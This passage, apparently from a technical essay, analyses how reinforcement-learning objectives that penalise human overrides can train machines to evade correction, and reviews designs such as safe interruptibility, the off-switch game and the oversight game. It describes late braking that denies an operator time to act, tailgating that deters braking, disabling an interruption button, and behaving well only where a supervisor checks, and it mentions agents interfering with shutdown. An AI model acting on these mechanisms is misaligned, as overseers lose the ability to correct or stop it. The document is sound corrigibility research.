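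- Overrides lower the machine's return, either through a penalty or through reward that it misses.
- The machine can make overrides rarer in some way other than performing better.
- Training finds that way.
- Nothing else in the objective outweighs the gain from using it.

If all four hold, training favours a machine that is harder to override, even if the machine doesn't want anything or represent that a person is there.

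A machine can drive through a town in two ways. Option A earns 9 points per drive, and the operator overrides it on 5% of drives. Option B approaches junctions faster and brakes later. It earns 8 points per drive, and the operator overrides it on only 1% of drives, because by the time she sees a problem it is usually too late to act. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per override, A scores an average of $9 - 0.05\lambda$ per drive and B scores $8 - 0.01\lambda$.

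| Penalty per override | Option A | Option B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 8.00 | A |
| 10 | 8.50 | 7.90 | A |
| 25 | 7.75 | 7.75 | Equal |
| 40 | 7.00 | 7.60 | B |

Any penalty above 25 makes B the better choice for the machine. If B causes as many problems as A, choosing B means the operator fails to correct a problem on 4% of drives. If each failure does 50 points of harm that the objective leaves out, B is really worth 6 points, while A is still worth 9.

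The designer hoped for an option C, careful driving that rarely needs correction. If C earns 8.5 points and the operator overrides it on 1% of drives, it beats B at every penalty and beats A once the penalty exceeds 12.5. In that case, the penalty works as intended. But if careful driving is slow and C earns only 7.5, B beats C at every penalty, because the deduction depends only on how often the operator steps in, regardless of her reasons for not doing so.

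#### Do overrides really lower the return?

Overrides sometimes raise the machine's score. Iavorskaia and colleagues give 10 points for success and −2 for failure, and deduct at most 0.098 for an override, so an operator who turns a failure into a success improves the result by almost 12 points. The machine benefits from this improvement if the learning method credits it with the operator's actions.

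That defeats the argument for such a system but creates the opposite problem. A machine that is rewarded when rescued has an incentive to get into trouble where someone will finish the task for it. Designers add the penalty partly to prevent this. In driving, overrides also tend to reduce reward even without a penalty, since a car arrives later when someone else brakes it.

#### Is there any way to avoid overrides except by doing better?

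In many training set-ups, the machine may have no way to distract or rush its supervisor. Wagener and colleagues use a software safety rule that checks every action, and in the driving comparisons of Wu and colleagues, a modelled human steps in under fixed conditions. With supervisors like these, a machine can reduce overrides only by avoiding the conditions that trigger them. If those conditions are well chosen, avoiding them means doing better.

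The machine's ordinary actions affect what a real person can see and how long she has to respond. A car can therefore resist her override using only its speed towards a junction and its distance from the car ahead, both of which it has to control anyway.

#### Would training find it?

A learner with a horizon of only a few seconds has little to gain from most schemes for influencing its supervisor. The robot arm of Iavorskaia and colleagues uses a discount factor of 0.97 at seven steps a second, so a deduction one minute away counts for about three millionths of its full value. The simulated car of Wu and colleagues uses a factor of 0.95 at ten steps a second, so a deduction ten seconds away counts for 0.6%. Neither would benefit from wearing an operator down over an afternoon. Such a learner may well be safe if it also has no influence over its supervisor within its horizon.

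But leaving someone too little time to override the machine is a short-term tactic. For the same simulated car, a deduction one second ahead still counts for 60% of its full value. Training also varies the machine's actions at random, so the machine will sometimes brake late. If late braking leads to fewer overrides, it scores better and becomes more common. A short horizon therefore rules out slow manipulation but not late braking. Engineers who want machines to complete longer tasks also have reason to lengthen the horizon.

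#### Doesn't the objective already punish dangerous driving?

Being overridden usually counts against the machine. Wu and colleagues' car loses 10 points in a collision, so a habit of braking too late would lower its score whenever it hit something. This penalty is the best reason to expect the incentive to be weak in practice, and how weak depends on the size of the penalty.

Suppose the car is in difficulty. If the person takes over, she will certainly get it through the junction, and the car scores $-10 + 10 = 0$. If she doesn't, it crashes with probability $c$ and otherwise gets through, for an expected score of $10 - 20c$. If we ignore discounting and the smaller terms, the car scores higher without her as long as $c$ is below 50%. With Iavorskaia and colleagues' numbers, the robot arm scores about 9.9 with a rescue and $10 - 12c$ without one, so it scores higher alone only if its chance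 of failure is below 0.8%.

These machines cannot refuse help, so the calculation shows only the direction in which training pushes their behavior. But it shows that penalizing an override as heavily as a crash is a bad idea. With a small override penalty, real failures still mainly determine what the machine learns. The penalty does nothing about harms that the designer never scored, such as frightening a cyclist.

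### Two cars on a narrow road

The incentive can arise without an intervention penalty. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn as they drive, earning points for arriving quickly and losing a few for getting too close to the car in front.

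Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, while Bob never intervenes. But when Bob's car is very close behind, Adam doesn't dare to brake in case it hits him. Bob's car therefore makes better progress when it tailgates, and it learns to do so if the time saved is worth more than the small deduction for tailgating. One day, on a snowy road, Adam's car is going too fast for the bends, and he can't slow down because Bob's car is right behind him.

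Adam's brakes still work, and his car would respond to him at once. In takeover terms, the override probability is still 1, but an attempt has become too dangerous. A test of the override mechanism would find no fault. Inspecting Adam's car alone would not help either, because what deters him is the behaviour of someone else's car.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose that both cars should ignore every step on which anyone overrode either of them. Bob's car would then learn only from the times when Adam wasn't braking. In those records, following distance doesn't affect speed, so tailgating brings no benefit and only incurs a deduction.

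For this to work, Bob's car has to know when Adam has intervened. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that learners that see only their own actions need this signal. In their proof, two machines each choose between two actions and score a point if they choose the same one. An operator sometimes forces the second machine to pick the action it already favours. With an exploration rate of 20%, the action the second machine doesn't favour earns the first machine a point 10% of the time when nobody interferes, and 5% when the operator intervenes half the time. The first machine can't tell an interruption from bad luck, so interruptions change what it learns.

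They consider the signal realistic because a learning machine already receives its reward from outside. That is true in a simulation, but on a real road rival manufacturers would have to broadcast every time a human driver touched the brake, and trust one another's broadcasts. Discarding data can also mislead a learner if people intervene because of how an action turned out. If the steps that ended on ice are always discarded, the car learns that its actions never lead there. They avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that interruptions depend only on the situation before the action.

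### A button in a warehouse

The two cars are hypothetical, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a small simulation that anyone can use to test a learning algorithm for a similar fault. A robot crosses a warehouse drawn as a grid. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. The direct route passes through a square where, half the time, an interruption holds the robot in place until the run ends after 100 steps. A longer route crosses a button that disables the interruption.

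If the direct route takes 7 steps, the robot scores 43 when nothing stops it and −100 when something does, an average of −28.5. If the route over the button takes 13 steps, the robot scores 37 every time. The button route has the better average as long as it takes no more than 78 steps. As with the two cars, the objective includes no penalty for being interrupted, and the lost reward alone makes pressing the button worthwhile.

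Leike and colleagues judge the robot by a second score, hidden from it, that counts only runs without an interruption. The direct route scores 43 on this measure and the other route scores 37. They call the measure imperfect because it can fail if a robot can tell in advance whether it will be interrupted.

Leike and colleagues ran two learning algorithms of the time on the whole set of tests. Both became good at earning the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score in tests where the two differ. This is unsurprising in the warehouse test, because the button was within easy reach and pressing it increased the reward. The test can catch an algorithm that responds to this incentive, but it can't show how often real machines will encounter a similar button.

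### What trained machines have done so far

Iavorskaia and colleagues' results with a robot arm are encouraging. On the easy peg task, the share of time under human control fell almost to zero during training, while the arm's success rate in separate evaluations rose from 36% to 100%. The higher success rate indicates that the arm had improved at the task and had not merely become harder to correct.

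The rival arm trained with HIL-SERL did find a shortcut. In 16% of trials it pushed the vent lid straight through the opening instead of fitting one edge at a time, which could have damaged the parts. A human operator supervised and corrected it throughout training. The shortcut bypassed the intended method, not the operator, so it supports the claim that training finds unintended methods but not that it finds ways to avoid overrides. In tests, some language-model agents have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but those tests don't isolate an override penalty as the cause.

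This evidence doesn't show that a robot or car learned to leave its operator too little time to intervene, but the experiments weren't designed to detect that. An engineer could test for it by planting known faults during training and measuring the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the last moment an override would help. If overrides become rarer while that time stays the same or grows, the machine is probably improving, but if the time shrinks as well, the operator may be losing her chance to intervene.

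### Companies judged by their disengagements

Under testing rules that took effect in 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and disengagements every year. A disengagement counted if the technology failed, or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The department published the reports, and journalists divided the miles by the disengagements to rank the companies.

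The department didn't fine anyone for a high number, but a poor ranking could embarrass a company in front of investors and the public. The first premise of the incentive argument therefore holds, with the company in place of the machine. A company could also lower the number in several ways without building a better car.

One way a company can reduce its disengagements is to choose easier roads. A car that needs one disengagement per 1,000 miles in the city and one per 20,000 on the motorway will have 100 disengagements over 100,000 miles of city driving. If the company moves 80% of those miles to the motorway, the total falls to 24, and the same car looks about four times as good.

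A company can also lower its disengagement count by telling test drivers to wait. A driver who takes over at the first doubt produces more disengagements than one who gives the car another second to correct itself, so the cautious driver's employer ranks lower. This is option B with a manager in place of a learning algorithm. The company can also classify a doubtful case as a matter of comfort rather than safety, and then it doesn't have to report it.

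Leading companies criticised the measure. In 2020 Waymo said that the figures gave little insight into how well its cars drove, and Kyle Vogt of Cruise called it a myth that they show whether a car is ready for the public. Companies have an interest in avoiding scrutiny, but these two had some of the best figures in the state, so they had less to gain than most from discrediting the measure. The reports also described each event, which could help a careful reader separate a software fault from a driver's precaution, but the ranking left out these descriptions.

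In April 2025 the department began formal rulemaking to replace the disengagement reports with reports on more specific events, including system failures that affect driving, vehicles that become stuck and hard braking. Companies would have less reason to discourage test drivers from taking over, because the public would no longer be counting takeovers. But a company could lower its hard-braking figure by making its cars brake later or less firmly. Uber added its one-second delay for a similar reason, to avoid unnecessary braking.

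## Cost designs that keep the machine willing to be overridden

Just as California's proposed rules would stop counting takeovers, engineers can keep overrides out of what a machine learns.

### Learning as if nobody will override

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing for that trip. If a trip takes as long as sorting, trips average 0.5 points, so the robot earns more by staying inside. The person meant only to keep the robot dry, but her interventions changed which job earns more points.

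Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data can create a new bias. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy. In state $s$, the robot takes action $a$ with probability

$$p\,I(s)\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - p\,I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the robot's learned policy, and $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is the policy the operator imposes, such as standing still. $I(s)$ is 1 in states where the operator signals an interruption and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ is the override probability. A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if $\pi$ approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task even as $p$ rises to 1. With such an algorithm, the warehouse robot would keep going outside whenever nobody stopped it, no matter how often it had rained.

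Whether an algorithm meets this standard can depend on one detail of its learning rule. Many algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target, which differs between two well-known algorithms:

| Algorithm | Target |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$ |
| Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{actual}})$ |

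Q-learning and Sarsa both update their value estimates toward a target, which is the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of an action in the next state. Q-learning uses the best action available in that state, even if the operator is about to stop the robot there. Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, so its target accounts for the reward lost to an interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with two states, which we can picture as rooms. A robot earns 0.9 points a step by staying in the first room. If it uses both rooms, it earns 1 point a step, but nothing for a step in which the operator interrupts it in the second room. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying in the first room is worth 1.8 points. Using both rooms is worth 2 points without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if at least half of the robot's steps in the second room end in an interruption.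 Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the second room, while Q-learning learns to use both.

A small change repairs Sarsa. When the operator forces an action, the update instead uses one drawn from the robot's own policy. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable machine must resist being switched off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's note *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the wider problem of building machines that accept correction.

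The proofs require the machine to keep trying every action in every state. If an operator always stops a robot one step from a cliff edge, it never learns where that step leads, so her stop signal must sometimes fail. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the signal fails with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the machine's $n$th visit to a state, or one time in ten on the hundredth visit. The signal gets a new chance to work at every step, so an operator who keeps pressing the button will soon stop the robot, but at a cliff edge a single failure may let it go over. In practice, engineers would let the robot learn about cliffs in a simulator, or accept that the proofs don't cover actions the robot never tries.

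The results also cover only the reward that a machine loses because someone interrupts it. Luo, Dong and colleagues deduct a point from the reward for the machine's last action before an override. That deduction is part of $r$, so a Q-learning machine would learn to avoid it like any other loss. A safely interruptible algorithm therefore doesn't cancel an intervention penalty the designer has added.

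### How different algorithms respond

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to anything that changes an action between the machine's choice and its execution, such as a safety filter or a damaged motor. The paper shows that the repaired Sarsa ignores interruptions even though it learns only about its own policy. This contradicts Leike and colleagues' suspicion that the deciding factor was whether an algorithm can learn about one policy while following another, as Q-learning can.

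They tested four algorithms on a task in which the machine chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and in either place can do the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 point more in either place. Before the machine acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the machine loses 3 points. One time in ten, the machine ends up in the place it didn't choose. Each algorithm settled on the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs, and the average scores below follow from the payoffs.

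| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Repaired Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Honest | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest everywhere, for comparison | Reality | Honest | Honest | 1.8 |

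Evolution strategies try many variants of a whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward. Here they found a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two algorithms with the worst scores are the most desirable, because they exploit the flaw openly, so the supervisor can see that the scoring needs fixing.

In the off-switch test of Leike and colleagues, Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa mostly did not press the button that disables the interruption, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies did. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa did worse than the other two in a test where a robot could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. They ignored the effects of the whisky, as they had ignored interruptions, and drank it.

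A designer can get both cases right by recording them differently. She records the operator's interruption as a forced action. For the whisky, she records the move the robot attempted and treats its stagger as part of the environment, so that Q-learning counts the loss. But she has to choose in advance how to record every kind of disturbance, including faults she may not have thought of.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a whole policy directly to increase reward, can easily be made safely interruptible. Evolution strategies are one such method, so the result in the table isn't encouraging.

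A machine can also go wrong after an override even if overrides never affected its training. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulates a drone that relies on a memory of recent traffic to avoid other aircraft. While a pilot or a safety system overrides the drone, this memory keeps updating on manoeuvres that the drone's own policy didn't choose, which makes the drone more likely to collide after it regains control. The paper tests three new designs that feed information about the interruption into the network. The best one reduced these later collisions by 74%, and uninterrupted flights went as well as before. So the machine may need information about an override, even though the override shouldn't affect its score.

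*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) examines hostile interference by adding an adversary alongside the machine and its operator. It shows a trade-off between the machine's chance of ending up following the best policy and its chance of escaping a danger the adversary has created.

### Making the machine uncertain about what the person wants

An operator usually has a reason for an override, but a machine that learns as if overrides never happen can't use that information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that treats a person's decision to allow or stop an action as evidence of the action's value. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and the robot receives the same payoff but is uncertain about $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait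 for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when $U$ is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. The expected values are then:

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | $E[U]$ |
| Switch itself off | $0$ |
| Wait for her decision | $E[\max(U, 0)]$ |

Since $\max(U,0)$ is never below $U$ or 0, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome from the action.

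Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −5 with probability 0.3. These numbers and the charges below are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Acting at once yields $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 5 = 5.5$. Waiting yields $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm. Her judgement is therefore worth 1.5 to the robot. If she pressed the switch at random 30% of the time, waiting would yield only $0.7 \times 5.5 = 3.85$, and the robot would do better to bypass her.

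Now suppose the designer charges the robot $c$ points for each shutdown. Waiting then yields $7 - 0.3c$, which is below 5.5 once $c$ exceeds 5, so a larger charge removes the robot's reason to wait. The limit of 5 is the size of the harm that a shutdown prevents, regardless of how likely that harm is. If the possible harms vary in size, the limit is their average over the cases in which she would press the switch.

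The charge is harmful because it applies only to the robot. If a shutdown really cost the person 6 points, perhaps because restarting takes a long time, she would accept the loss of 5 rather than press the switch, and a robot that shared her costs would be right to act at once. But if the shutdown costs her nothing, a charge of 6 makes the robot bypass a switch that she would have been right to press.

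People also make mistakes, so let $e$ be the chance that she decides wrongly, in either direction. Acting at once always yields 5.5. Without a charge, waiting yields $7(1-e) - 1.5e$, or $7 - 8.5e$, which is better than acting only if $e$ is below about 0.18. The next table combines errors with charges.

| Chance of a wrong decision | Waiting, no charge | Waiting, charge of 2 | Waiting, charge of 6 |
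|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 6.40 | 5.20 |
| 0.1 | 6.15 | 5.47 | 4.11 |
| 0.2 | 5.30 | 4.54 | 3.02 |

A charge of 2 doesn't change the robot's choice if the human never errs, but it is just enough to make bypassing her the better choice if she errs 10% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which she is more likely to be wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its gain from waiting is

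$$G = \sigma^2\,E\!\left[\frac{d\pi_h}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

where $\pi_h$ is the probability that she allows the action and $P(C)$ is the chance that she reverses what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would lose if her reversals were random. The first is what it gains because she allows good actions more often than bad ones, and it depends on the robot's uncertainty.

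This is also the design's main weakness. If the robot learns enough to put the chance of a good outcome at 0.99, waiting for the person gains only 0.05, and a human error rate of just over 0.5% cancels that gain. Not waiting is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a false sensor reading can make a robot just as confident, and that is when the person most needs to be able to stop it.

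A designer could make the robot more uncertain about what the person wants than the evidence supports, but the robot would then be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose between. Their result that an uncertain robot has reason to leave its off switch enabled assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot has other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and decide for itself.

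### Giving both parties the same objective

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the off-switch game to many steps without relying on uncertainty about what the person wants. They cite a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead a machine to resist shutdown even if its objective is correct.

In their model, a fixed policy proposes an action at each step. A layer around that policy chooses whether to "play", which carries out the action, or to "ask". At the same moment, the person chooses whether to "trust" the machine or "oversee" it.

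| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plays | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| Machine asks | Proposed action goes ahead | Person can replace it or shut the machine down |

If the machine plays instead of asking, the person cannot override it. Overman and Bayati exclude such overrides to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impossible or too costly. In the terms of the takeover model, the override probability is zero until the machine asks. A driver who sees people working beside the lane can choose to oversee, but her choice has no effect if the car hasn't detected them and plays. The model therefore addresses when a machine should seek help, but it gives a person no way to intervene when she notices a danger that the machine has missed.

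In the main version, both parties receive the same reward:

$$R = -kV - c_{\text{ask}}A - c_{\text{over}}O$$

Here $V$ is 1 if an unsafe action goes ahead, $A$ is 1 if the machine asks, and $O$ is 1 if the person oversees. Each is 0 otherwise. The designer sets the penalty $k$ and the two costs, and must specify which actions are unsafe.

#### What the two theorems guarantee

Under the first theorem, if the machine gains by playing instead of asking in some state, the person doesn't lose by it. The theorem assumes a potential game like the one in *Flip Co-op*, and that being asked less often doesn't reduce any part of the person's value that lies outside the function the two parties share. The second assumption could fail for a drowsy operator if questions help keep her awake.

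If the rewards are identical, both assumptions hold and the theorem is trivial, since anything that raises one party's score raises the other's. A more informative version lets each party's reward include a private part of at most $\kappa$ points per step. The person can then lose at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ when the machine gains by playing. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that is 40 points, so even small disagreements can make the guarantee very weak.

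The second theorem assumes identical rewards and at least one pair of policies that never leads to an unsafe action. If a pair has the lowest total cost of asking and overseeing among all such pairs, neither party can reduce that cost by changing only its own policy without making an unsafe action possible. This follows almost directly from how the pair is defined, and it doesn't show that learning will find that pair.

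Learning could settle on something much worse. The next table shows the shared reward at a step where the proposed action is unsafe. It uses the costs from one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, which were 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plays | −50.0 | −50.1 |
| Machine asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The outcome is by far the best when the machine asks and the person oversees. But if the machine acts without asking and the person trusts it, neither can improve the result alone, because a correction requires the machine to ask and the person to oversee. Overman and Bayati rely on a proof that independent learners in such games converge to a stable pair of policies. This unsafe pair is also stable, so the proof doesn't guarantee safety.

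#### A lava field and an assistant with tools

In that experiment, a policy first learned to cross a grid of dirt paths and grass. Overman and Bayati then put lava in three places on its route. The simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so her corrections were random safe moves. Both parties began by intervening about half the time, which gave them many chances to discover that asking and overseeing worked together. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the combined policy still reached the goal. Each party's intervention rate fell to 28.2%, which would still be a heavy load for a real operator.

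Their second experiment used two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one as the machine and one in the person's role. The 144 scenarios involved an assistant with access to tools such as email or payment services. In one, a user asks it to place a first trade without giving the amount or saying whether to buy or sell. Overman and Bayati trained the models on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. These are the averages over ten training runs:

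| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Machine asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Person" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The models clearly learned to tell risky steps from safe ones, although the descriptions didn't label them. But the scenarios made the right choice easy once a model had recognised the risk, because oversight always made a risky step safe and skipping oversight usually led to harm. A real person can be slow or wrong, and Overman and Bayati haven't yet tested the method with people. With about two risky steps per task, the machine would fail to ask at one of them in a little over 1% of tasks, and nobody could then stop it.

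### Treating an override as a corrected example

When a person overrides a robot, she also demonstrates what she would do in its place. Engineers can train the robot to copy her, with no deduction for the override. For a steering command, training minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl(\hat u(s_i) - u_h(s_i)\bigr)^2$$

over the recorded states $s_i$ in which she was in control, where $\hat u$ is the robot's command and $u_h$ is hers. These overrides have already happened, so a policy can't improve its score by preventing them. The car that approached junctions too fast for its operator to react would gain nothing from having fewer overrides.

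*I3L* (2026) compares corrections with ordinary demonstrations on eight tasks for robots with arms, some of them on mobile bases. The robots' average success rate was 25.6% at first. It rose by 32.7 percentage points after 100 extra demonstrations, and by 68.3 points, to 93.9%, after 100 corrected attempts, collected over four rounds in which people took over when needed. Corrections start from the awkward positions robots get into, which expert demonstrations rarely include.

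*RaC* (2025) requires operators to bring the robot back to a familiar situation before correcting the task, and to end the attempt after the intervention. If the attempt continued, the robot would practise the later stages from positions that the operator had helped to create and that it might not reach by itself.

Copying works best when the person's actions are good, and often they aren't. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to operate robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so *Q-OIL* recommends using corrections as soft guidance. This need not conflict with the large gains in *I3L*, since a correction can rescue an attempt even if many of its movements are clumsy. *ROVE* (2026) also treats corrections as varying in quality, because humanoid robots are hard to operate remotely. It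 cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover caused sudden jumps and worse performance afterwards.

A penalty like Luo and colleagues' uses only the timing of an override, so clumsy corrections matter less. In the *Q-OIL* data, people tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, which supports the idea that timing is informative. A designer who drops the penalty to avoid its incentive problem therefore also loses some useful information.

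She can recover part of it without a penalty. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses the timing of a correction to help infer the person's goal. It also describes methods that assume the person prefers the corrected movement to the original, but not that the corrected movement is the best possible. Any of these methods can mislead a robot that can't represent the reason for the correction. If a driver swerves around a pothole that the car can't detect, the car may learn to swerve on that kind of road.

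A lack of corrections can also mislead the machine. Some methods treat uncorrected actions as evidence of the person's trust. If she was looking at her phone, the machine will learn from its mistakes as if she had approved them.

### Keeping the switching cost out of the driving policy

Designers can also keep a takeover cost in the system but leave it out of the driving policy's objective. The policy then minimises only running costs such as delay and collisions. A separate rule determines who should drive by comparing the costs-to-go with the takeover costs, using thresholds like those in *Flip-Team*.

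In the earlier example of driving through a town, deducting 40 for each override made option B, which brakes late, score higher than option A. If the 40 appears only in the switching rule, the driving policy's scores are still 9 for A and 8 for B, so A remains the better choice. The switching rule can use the 40 to decide whether a problem is serious enough to trouble the operator.

This works only if the driving policy can't improve its score by influencing the rule. A fixed policy can't, so the one inside Overman and Bayati's game never learns to avoid oversight, although the layer around it could. If the driving policy keeps learning on the road, takeovers that delay the car still reduce its reward. It then has an incentive to avoid them again, unless its learning algorithm is unaffected by takeovers, as Q-learning is.

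Recent robots partly separate doing a task from watching for reasons to interrupt it. *Tripwire* (Chen, Yang and Gan, 2026) describes a system in which a robot policy does the physical work while a small program watches for events such as a person coming within 0.3 metres. When the program detects one, the system halts the policy and returns control to an AI agent, which decides what to do next. With the strongest robot policy, the safety rate was 81.3%, compared with 61.3% when the agent could reconsider only after an action had finished.

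The AI agent writes these programs and can rewrite them during the task. In one example, a program halted the robot because of a spot that a person had just left, so the agent changed what the program looked for. The change was sensible, but a rule that a machine can rewrite gives much less protection from that machine. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned agent decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, though a human can still take over. The robot policy and this agent learn together, so the robot's behaviour can affect how the agent learns to supervise it. Neither project tested whether separation removes the incentive to avoid human overrides.

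### Would an indifferent machine look after its own override?

A common objection is that a machine that neither seeks nor avoids overrides has no reason to keep them possible. It loses nothing if its off switch breaks, and it gains nothing by waking an operator who has fallen asleep. In the earlier handover example, alerting the driver and handing over if she responded had an average cost of 3.45, while stopping at once cost 10. A machine that plans as though nobody will ever take over expects to stop even if it alerts her, so it calculates that the alert would raise the cost from 10 to 12.

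The research supports this objection. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier work on shutdown by Soares and colleagues could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Orseau and Armstrong say their method doesn't solve scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, for which the machine should finish or secure its work in advance. They suspect this may need a completely different solution.

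One reply is that the learning machine doesn't have to do these jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build override mechanisms outside an AI agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. A separate circuit can test the off switch every morning, and a fixed rule can issue takeover requests, as UNECE's lane-keeping rules require. This approach works well for buttons and alarms, but it wouldn't have helped Adam, whose brakes worked but who couldn't use them because another car was too close behind.

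A machine that is uncertain about what a person wants has its own reason to let her override it. In the off-switch example, her correct judgement is worth 1.5 points, so the robot should give up as much as 1.5 points to repair a broken switch. If she is so drowsy that she decides at random, the robot gets 2.75 by waiting for her and 5.5 by acting alone. But if waking her lowers the payoff by 1 and she then judges correctly, waking her and waiting yields a net 6. A working switch is worth less to the robot as its confidence grows, falling to 0.05 points at 99% confidence.

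A designer could also reward the machine for leaving the person able to intervene. In the town-driving example with a penalty of 40 per override, late-braking option B scored 7.6 and careful option A scored 7. Deducting 2 points from any drive that leaves the operator less than three seconds to react would lower B to 5.6 and put A ahead again. The deduction has to depend on how much time she has, not on how often she takes over, because rewarding takeovers would give the machine an incentive to cause them. The designer would still have to plant faults on a test track to find out whether three seconds is enough for someone who has been driving in that car for an hour.
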